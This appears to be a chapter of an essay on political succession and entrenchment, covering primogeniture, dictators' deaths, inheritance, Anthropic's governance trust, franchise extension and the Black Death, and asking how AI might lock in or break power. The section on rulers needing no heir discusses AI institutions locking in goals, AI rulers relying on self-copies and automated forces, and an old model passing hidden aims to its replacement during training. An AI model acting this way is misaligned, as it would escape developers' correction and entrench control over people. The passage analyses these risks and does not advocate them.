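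Most of the states that lasted over the centuries used primogeniture, the rule under which a king's death changed least. It sometimes put a child or an incompetent heir on the throne, and at first the states that used it lost more kings to foreign enemies than other states did, though later they lost fewer. Of the 19 states that practised it throughout, 10 still existed in 1800, and only Mallorca had fallen to conquest. None of the 11 states that always used another rule survived.

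Where the succession was unclear, a king's death could be a disaster for his subjects too. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) uses monarchs' natural deaths in 28 states over 800 years and finds that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, though less under primogeniture. These wars interrupted the ruling family's hold on power, but another family usually took its place.

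### What a leader's death changes

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after an ordinary change of leader is weak evidence of the leaders' own effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by comparing growth in the five years before and the five years after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000.

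On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader's death. But it changed more than it usually does from one five-year period to the next, as expected if some successors were better and others worse than the leaders they replaced. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so by chance alone the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. Around the deaths the variance was 31% higher, an increase of about 4.5. Two leaders contribute to each difference, so each accounts for about 2.25. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so a leader who is one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 points a year. The true figure is higher if successors tend to resemble their predecessors.

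The estimate for autocrats is 2.1 points. Leaders' deaths had no detectable effect in democracies or in autocracies with political parties. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a leader's death should matter most where nobody else had a say in decisions.

Growth sometimes changes sharply after a leader dies, but the record gives little reason to expect a better successor. Mozambique's output per person fell by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. Jones and Olken warn that any single case may be a coincidence, and Easterly and Pennings (2020) found in *Leader Value Added* that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Growth also did not improve more after the death of a leader who had been old or long in office.

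### When dictators die in office

Modern dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, 87% of the regimes were still in power one year after the death, and 76% were after five years. When autocrats left office in other ways, 43% of regimes lasted one more year and 32% lasted five. Coups took place in 6% of the years in which an autocrat died, compared with 32% of the years in which one left by other means.

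This comparison exaggerates how harmless a dictator's death is to the regime. Dictators also leave office through coups and revolts, which are often attempts to end the regime, and a dictator who stays in office until death probably had a strong regime to begin with. A fairer comparison would be with similar regimes whose dictators stayed alive. Still, the survival rates are high, given that many people expect a dictator's death to bring chaos or reform. The officials around a dead dictator are mostly people who chose to support him, and they risk losing their positions if they fight among themselves.

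Parties and armies make a dictatorship more likely to survive its leader's death. About 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. A personal ruler can also prepare the succession by creating a new elite. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that such rulers help their chosen successor build a following outside the existing inner circle. In North Korea, the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice.

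A leader's death can lead to changes in a regime's economic rules even when the regime survives. When Uzbekistan's president Islam Karimov died in 2016, the constitution gave his powers to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead. Mirziyoyev kept the authoritarian political system largely intact. Yet by 2021, the International Labour Organization found that the state had stopped its systematic use of forced labour in the cotton harvest. Karimov's death had put in charge a leader who was willing to give up one of the country's most extractive practices.

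### Divided estates and families that recover

Primogeniture keeps private fortunes, as well as kingdoms, together. Suppose a landowner has 1,000 acres, and every man in the family has three sons. If the sons inherit equal shares, each great-grandson ends up with about 37 acres. Under primogeniture, one great-grandson has all 1,000 and the other 26 have none.

Equal division, called *partible inheritance*, does less to break up fortunes if daughters inherit too and rich families marry one another. If every couple has two children, each child inherits half an estate and marries someone with half of an equally large one, so each new couple is as rich as their parents. Division still seems to have spread land more widely in practice. Bartels, Jäger and Obergruber (2020), in *Long-Term Effects of Equal Sharing*, compared neighbouring parts of Germany with different inheritance customs and found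 that land ownership was more equal where families had divided their land.

Families can also recover from losing much of their property. Emancipation wiped out the wealth that white Southerners had held in enslaved people. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white households that had been equally rich in 1860. Those that had owned more slaves were much poorer by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped them more than inherited skills did.

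China's Communists went further by taking the elite's land and, during the Cultural Revolution, closing schools and universities. *Persistence Through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), finds that this removed most of the elite's advantage for one generation. But grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people and have 11% more years of schooling. Their families had apparently passed on attitudes, knowledge and contacts that the state couldn't confiscate. These families recovered some of their status, but their income advantage is far from the power to rule the country.

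Political power can also run in families, even in democracies. In *Political Dynasties*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009) used close elections to the US Congress to test whether holding office helps a politician's relatives. Members who narrowly won re-election, and so served longer, were more likely than those who narrowly lost to have a relative enter Congress later. But the share of members from such families fell from about 11% before the Civil War to about 7% after 1966, and it was lower where elections were more competitive.

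### Founders who leave and a trust that doesn't expire

Companies can outlive their founders, so a company's rules determine whether its founders' control ends when they die. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has one body whose control depends on particular people and another whose control doesn't.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. This share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a different share, which has no expiry date and lets the trust elect a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the existing trustees appoint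 new ones and can renew their own one-year terms without limit.

A body that chooses its own members can become as entrenched as the party officials Michels described. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the trust as a check on commercial pressure, run by people with no financial stake in the company, and that check would end if the trust's share expired. A permanent trust can preserve a limit on power, as a constitution does, as easily as it can entrench power.

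The trust's share has no expiry date, but its position is still not fully secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and expects it to run the company only once enough founders have left. Even then, formal authority may not be enough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

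### Rulers that need no heir

An advanced enough AI system might never need a successor. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do at least what people can do, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift partly because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently after the founders are gone. An AI institution could keep exact copies of its original systems and run one to ask what the founders meant if a dispute arose.

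Storing many copies would also protect the goals from accidental damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and once a year the institution restores the faulty copies to match the majority. With 5 copies, a majority would be faulty about once in 100,000 years, and with 11, about once in 2 billion years. Human heirs preserve a ruler's aims far less reliably. If each has a 90% chance of sharing the previous ruler's aims, the chance that ten in a row do so is 35%. With reigns of average length under primogeniture, ten successions take little more than two centuries.

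The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, which may be badly wrong for AI. Identical systems have the same weaknesses, so an attack or a persuasive argument that changed one could change them all. Copying also can't correct goals that were wrong from the start. Finnveden and colleagues assume that engineers will have largely solved the alignment problem, but current methods are far too unreliable to do that.

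Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution has the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, so that no rival can destroy it. Their argument is therefore about how long such dominance could last, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and its founders could choose to leave room for later changes. But a ruler who feared what successors might do would have good reason not to. Control would not have to last for millions of years to matter, since a few centuries would outlast nearly every dynasty.

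A ruler who never dies would face a worse crown-prince problem. The son in the earlier example waits because he expects the king to die in 15 years. If the king were immortal, waiting would get the son nothing, and anyone who wanted the throne would have to take it. An AI ruler could avoid this danger by relying on copies of itself that shared its goals and had no ambitions of their own, but it couldn't count on people or rival systems to be as patient.

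AI could help a human dictator manage his succession without making him immortal. He could order automated security forces to obey his heir only after he died naturally. Naming an heir would then no longer give the heir an army while the dictator was alive, and the heir would not have to win over the dictator's soldiers after taking power. This might make successions safer than primogeniture did. The heir could still have different aims, as Mirziyoyev did, unless the dictator had also left the machines orders that no heir could change.

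So far, AI systems have been replaced much sooner than kings. Developers release new models every few months and retire old ones, and a law could turn this practice into a kind of term limit. But a new model may preserve the old one's influence, just as a dictator's successor may continue the same regime. If an old model helps to train and test its replacement, it could pass on its aims, including any that the developers had failed to notice.

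## How entrenched systems have been broken

Most dictatorships continue after their dictators are gone, but some entrenched systems have ended permanently. About half of England's people were serfs in 1300, but only a few thousand were by 1500. Between 1832 and 1884, a British Parliament dominated by landowners gave the vote to most of the country's men. In both cases, someone had leverage over the people in charge. Whether entrenched systems could still be broken this way in an economy run by AI depends on where that leverage came from.

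### Critical junctures

In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson call a major event that upsets a society's existing balance of power a *critical juncture*. Small differences between countries can then lead them to develop in opposite directions. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, give a stricter definition: a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. The period only has to be short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later. The definition also requires specifying the outcome, since a crisis that remakes a country's political parties may not change its courts.

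Their example is which side of the road people drive on. A few powerful people settled this in much of Europe, whereas in Arthur's account of lock-in, it would emerge gradually from many drivers' accidental choices. Paris made keeping right official in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule as far as Poland.

Many scholars identify critical junctures by starting from a major change and tracing it back to its origin. Capoccia and Kelemen object that this leaves out crises that could have brought major change but didn't. Capoccia's work on interwar Europe therefore compares democracies that survived a crisis with others that collapsed. This reduces hindsight bias, but researchers still have to judge what could have happened, which nobody can observe. Acemoglu and Robinson's version has a further weakness, because anyone can find some small difference between two countries after they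 have diverged. A fair test has to measure the difference as it was before the shock.

### Why the plague freed serfs only in the west

The Black Death killed perhaps 40% of Europeans around 1350, making workers scarce. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law, but each did better by hiring a runaway at the going rate than by leaving fields empty, and workers gained more by moving than they lost in fines. Serfdom faded mainly because serfs left. By 1450 the richest tenth of Europeans held about half of all wealth, down from at least 65% before the plague.

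East of the river Elbe, landowners eventually tied peasants more tightly to their estates. One likely reason is that eastern peasants had few strong towns to flee to, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests.

Dittmar and Bosshart (2021), in *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence*, examine why those towns were weak, using records of more than 2,000 German-speaking cities. Before the plague, construction followed similar trends on both sides of the Elbe. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the eastern cities fell by a third relative to both earlier trends and the west. The same gap opened between 343 eastern and 342 western cities within 100 kilometres of the border, which had similar soil, transport and exposure to plague.

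The two sides already differed politically before the plague. Many rival princes divided the west, so cities there could more easily resist any one of them. In the east, princes had founded many of the cities themselves and granted them standard charters. When the plague shifted income from landowners to workers and towns, rulers tried to take back what they had conceded. Western cities fought this and won their own councils and courts, while eastern cities mostly did not. Dittmar and Bosshart measure the political differences as they stood before the plague, which largely avoids the problem of hindsight.

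But their account depends on a long chain of events. Eastern nobles' estates did not expand until the 1500s, about 150 years after the plague, when demand for grain rose and new laws stopped peasants from moving. Peters (2023) adds in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death* that serfdom went against rulers' interests, and that nobles could impose it where rulers depended on them for money. This fits the evidence on cities, since a ruler with poor towns has fewer other people to tax or borrow from.

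The plague may also have been more severe in some places than in others. According to Broadstreet's *How the Black Death Changed European History*, the easternmost German lands had only minor outbreaks. That may explain part of the difference farther east, but it can't explain the gap along the Elbe.

### Votes instead of promises

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich gave the poor the vote to prevent revolution, even though poor voters could then tax them. In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years, and in those years the rich can offer them money or the vote. The poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The vote, however, lets the poor set taxes every year, and the model assumes that the rich can't take it back.

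Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the average income is 100. A revolt would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to share the rest, giving them 62.5 each. Taxes can't exceed 40%, because people would then hide their income. Under democracy, a 40% tax shared out equally would give a poor person 50 + 0.4 × (100 − 50) = 70. If each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. A revolt is then worth 625 to a poor person, democracy 700, and doing nothing 500.

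A single year of maximum transfers adds only 20. If the threat returns in each later year with probability *q*, and the rich pay whenever it does, the poor can expect

500 + 20 + 180*q*.

| Chance of a threat in any later year | Value of transfers without the vote | Better than a revolt (625)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 520 | no |
| 25% | 565 | no |
| 50% | 610 | no |
| 75% | 655 | yes |
| 100% | 700 | yes |

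Payments alone prevent a revolt only if the poor can threaten one in more than 58% of years. A poor population organised well enough to always pose a threat may therefore never get the vote, because it can rely on being paid. Greater inequality raises this threshold. If the poor earned 40 and the average income stayed at 100, it would be 93%. If taxes could not exceed 20%, democracy would be worth only 600 to the poor, so even giving them the vote would not prevent a revolt.

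The paper leaves out the possibility that people who expect to win the vote in the next crisis may accept money in this one. In the example, this makes the outcome uncertain when the threat arises in about 12% to 58% of years. The rich then sometimes grant the vote and sometimes gamble that money will be enough.

Acemoglu and Robinson find the same logic in history. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first big electoral reform after years of riots, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Under the resulting act of 1832, only 813,000 of about 24 million people could vote. The next reform, in 1867, followed riots in London's Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Germany's well-organised workers got a welfare state, but their parliament could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came only after Germany's defeat in the First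 World War.

### Whether fear was the reason

The threat of revolt is hard to measure because a threat that wins concessions never becomes a revolt. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these could encourage rebels at home and alarm their rulers. In European data from 1820 to 1938, one additional revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform, which would raise a 4% chance in a given year to about 7%.

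A hidden difference between countries is unlikely to explain this result, because it would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as everything Aidt and Jensen control for. It is harder to rule out that news of a revolution spread democratic ideas as well as fear, although they do control for the spread of Enlightenment thought.

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) finds that, before Britain's reform of 1832, voters who lived near the farm workers' riots of 1830 moved towards candidates who favoured reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831. It finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support mattered a good deal, and that some members backed the bill because their own counties would gain seats.

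*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) finds that when the tsar's government introduced elected local assemblies in Russia in the 1860s, peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent. This matches the model's oddest prediction, but later redistribution did not follow the pattern expected if votes worked as a commitment. Officials may simply have given less representation to peasants they distrusted for rebelling often.

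*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) argues that an elite can gain from extending the vote even when nobody threatens it. Suppose there are 100 voters, and the 40 with no fixed loyalty decide elections. A politician with a budget of 100 can pay those 40 voters 2.5 each or build a sewer worth 2 to every voter. Paying them wins more votes, and the other 60 get nothing. If the electorate grows to 1,000, with 400 unattached voters, the same budget gives each of them only 0.25, so the politician builds the sewer, which is still worth 2 to every voter. The 60 who got nothing before now benefit, so a majority of the original 100 voters gain from extending the vote.

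British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, much of it for drains, clean water and paved roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to under 1% for most of the century, which is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that extending the vote leads to redistribution. Taxes did rise from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, which fits their theory, though the First World War accounts for some of the increase.

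Historians also disagree about how dangerous the British poor were. In April 1848 the Chartists, a mass movement for workers' votes, called a demonstration in London that came to little. "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke," Prince Albert wrote the next day. Lizzeri and Persico regard their explanation as a complement to the threat of revolt, which seems right. Theirs better explains the reform of 1832, but the later reforms fit better with fear and redistribution.

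Evidence from around the world also suggests that governments extended the vote for more than one reason. *Conquered or Granted?* finds that poorer classes mostly got the vote in response to revolutionary threats, while women got it mostly because politicians expected it to help them in elections.

### When the elite splits

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, England's elite turned against King James II. James, a Catholic, had alienated both main parties by giving Catholics army posts and trying to pack Parliament with his supporters. Seven prominent men from both parties invited his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, to intervene. William landed with some 15,000 soldiers, several of James's senior officers changed sides, and James fled to France. Parliament then passed the Bill of Rights, which barred the crown from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without parliamentary consent.

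Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these limits made the crown's promises believable, because a king who needed Parliament's consent could not easily cheat his lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697. Critics reply that interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders may not have been very reassured. A long war with France also gave the government a pressing reason to borrow.

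The men who removed James II did not need poor people's labor to be valuable or their revolt to be a threat, and they did little to help them. The settlement shared power among people with property. It also depended on a foreign army and on English officers willing to desert.

### Reform by foreign armies

French armies occupied much of western Germany from the 1790s and abolished guilds, feudal dues and the nobility's legal privileges. Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, found that the areas with the most thorough reforms became more urban, mainly after 1850. They argue that France chose these areas for military reasons, not for their economic prospects. Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley have disputed the dating of the reforms and the claim that they caused the growth. Coal is also a plausible rival explanation, because the growth came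 decades after the reforms and some of the occupied areas had a lot of coal.

After the Second World War, the American occupation made Japanese landlords sell most of their rented land to their tenants. South Korea's 1949 reform redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan's reforms, from 1949 to 1953, redistributed about a quarter. Taiwan's government had just arrived from the mainland and its members owned little land on the island, so other people bore most of the loss.

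Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the Korean and Taiwanese reforms as a response to the threat of communism, which came from abroad but could also have led to revolt in the villages. In their model, a transfer large enough for poor families to start accumulating wealth makes later revolts less attractive and can postpone democracy for a long time. South Korea and Taiwan did remain dictatorships until the late 1980s. Land reform broke the landlords' power there and may have helped the generals and party leaders who replaced them.

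These are favourable cases. Foreign armies have imposed extractive rules at least as readily, as Peru and the Belgian Congo show.

### Botswana before the diamonds

Botswana was one of the poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, and then had one of the fastest-growing economies for three decades. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson trace this growth partly to limits on power that predated the state. Tswana chiefs had to discuss important decisions in a public assembly, the *kgotla*, where ordinary men could criticise them. In 1895 three chiefs travelled to London to stop Cecil Rhodes's company from taking over their land. Britain then left Tswana institutions mostly alone, perhaps because it saw little in the country worth taking.

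Leadership also mattered in Botswana. Seretse Khama, the first president, was heir to the chieftaincy of the Bangwato, one of the largest Tswana groups. In 1967, before diamond mining began, his government transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state. The first big mine opened on Bangwato land, so he had given up his own group's claim to a fortune. State ownership gave the tribes less reason to fight one another for the diamonds.

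It's impossible to tell from one country whether the assemblies, the president or luck made the difference. Botswana is also very unequal. The same party governed the country for 58 years, although it left office peacefully after losing the 2024 election.

### Which exits AI would close

After the Black Death, landowners competed for the surviving workers, and that competition broke their agreement to hold wages down. AI would have the opposite effect, because employers with capable machines would have no reason to compete for people. Workers whose tasks AI could not yet do might gain leverage, but only until AI could do them.

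The threat of revolt weakens if rulers no longer need human soldiers. If automated forces could put down any uprising, the rich in the franchise model would have no reason to offer money or the vote. People who already have the vote would also be less secure. In the model, the vote is a lasting commitment because it is hard to take away from organised citizens. If AI made that easy, the vote would be little more binding than a promise. If AI companies could easily move their profits abroad, voters could not impose as high a tax, so the vote would be less valuable even where it was safe. A few saboteurs could still damage power lines and data centres, but that would give leverage to small groups willing to use violence, not to the public.

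Divisions within the elite don't depend on anyone's labour, so company heads, generals and politicians will still have reason to fear one another, and some may want elections and courts as protection against their rivals. Lizzeri and Persico's reasoning could also still apply, since cholera has modern equivalents, such as engineered diseases, that the rich can't easily escape. But James II fell because his officers deserted. If all of a ruler's machines obeyed one person, rivals would have nobody to win over, so it matters a great deal whether several people or institutions control the machines. A split might also end in a bargain that left everyone else out, as the one in 1688 largely did. Rivals look for public support only when it is useful to them, for example when elections still decide who governs.

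Outside pressure could remain strong as long as countries depend on one another for goods such as chips. But to apply it, foreign governments would have to care how another country treated its people, and most have cared more about trade and security. If AI weakened the public in every country at once, there might be no government left with a reason to press for reform.

The remaining option is reform before power shifts, which requires people with leverage now to set limits that will still work later. Botswana did this with its minerals, and Norway did so less deliberately by building strong institutions before it found oil. Both also relied on officials who could refuse orders. Limits on AI would need a similar safeguard, such as a rule that no single person can command all of a country's automated forces.

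### Whether there is a window now

Supporters of a token tax think governments have only a limited time to act, and the franchise model gives this view some support. Workers who expect AI to replace them are like the poor in a year of unrest, with leverage that may soon be gone. They would do better to use it to gain lasting power than to win a payment that a later government could stop. Ownership of AI companies or a legal veto over some uses of AI might give them such power, provided somebody could still enforce these rights.

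In some respects, this looks like a fairly good time to make demands. Payroll data show no economy-wide displacement yet, so most workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. The American elections of November 2026 also made strong AI legislation more likely. But people who have not yet lost anything have less reason to make demands, and they may have less power to back up those demands by the time they do make them.

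It's hard to tell whether the arrival of AI is a critical juncture. If AI replaces people a little at a time, it may be closer to what Capoccia and Kelemen call a tipping point, where a slowly building cause crosses a threshold. In such a process, no short period stands out as the time when choices matter most. Acting early would still be easier than acting late, but one round of reform would probably not be enough.

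Acting early also has risks. Governments know little about what they would be regulating in ten years, and if they make rules hard to repeal, they will struggle to remove the ones that turn out to be wrong. A leader could also claim that time to act is running out and demand emergency powers, which would concentrate power sooner.

Some of the advantage of acting early on AI is gone. Botswana passed its mineral law before anyone had grown rich on its diamonds, whereas AI companies already have wealthy owners who spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.
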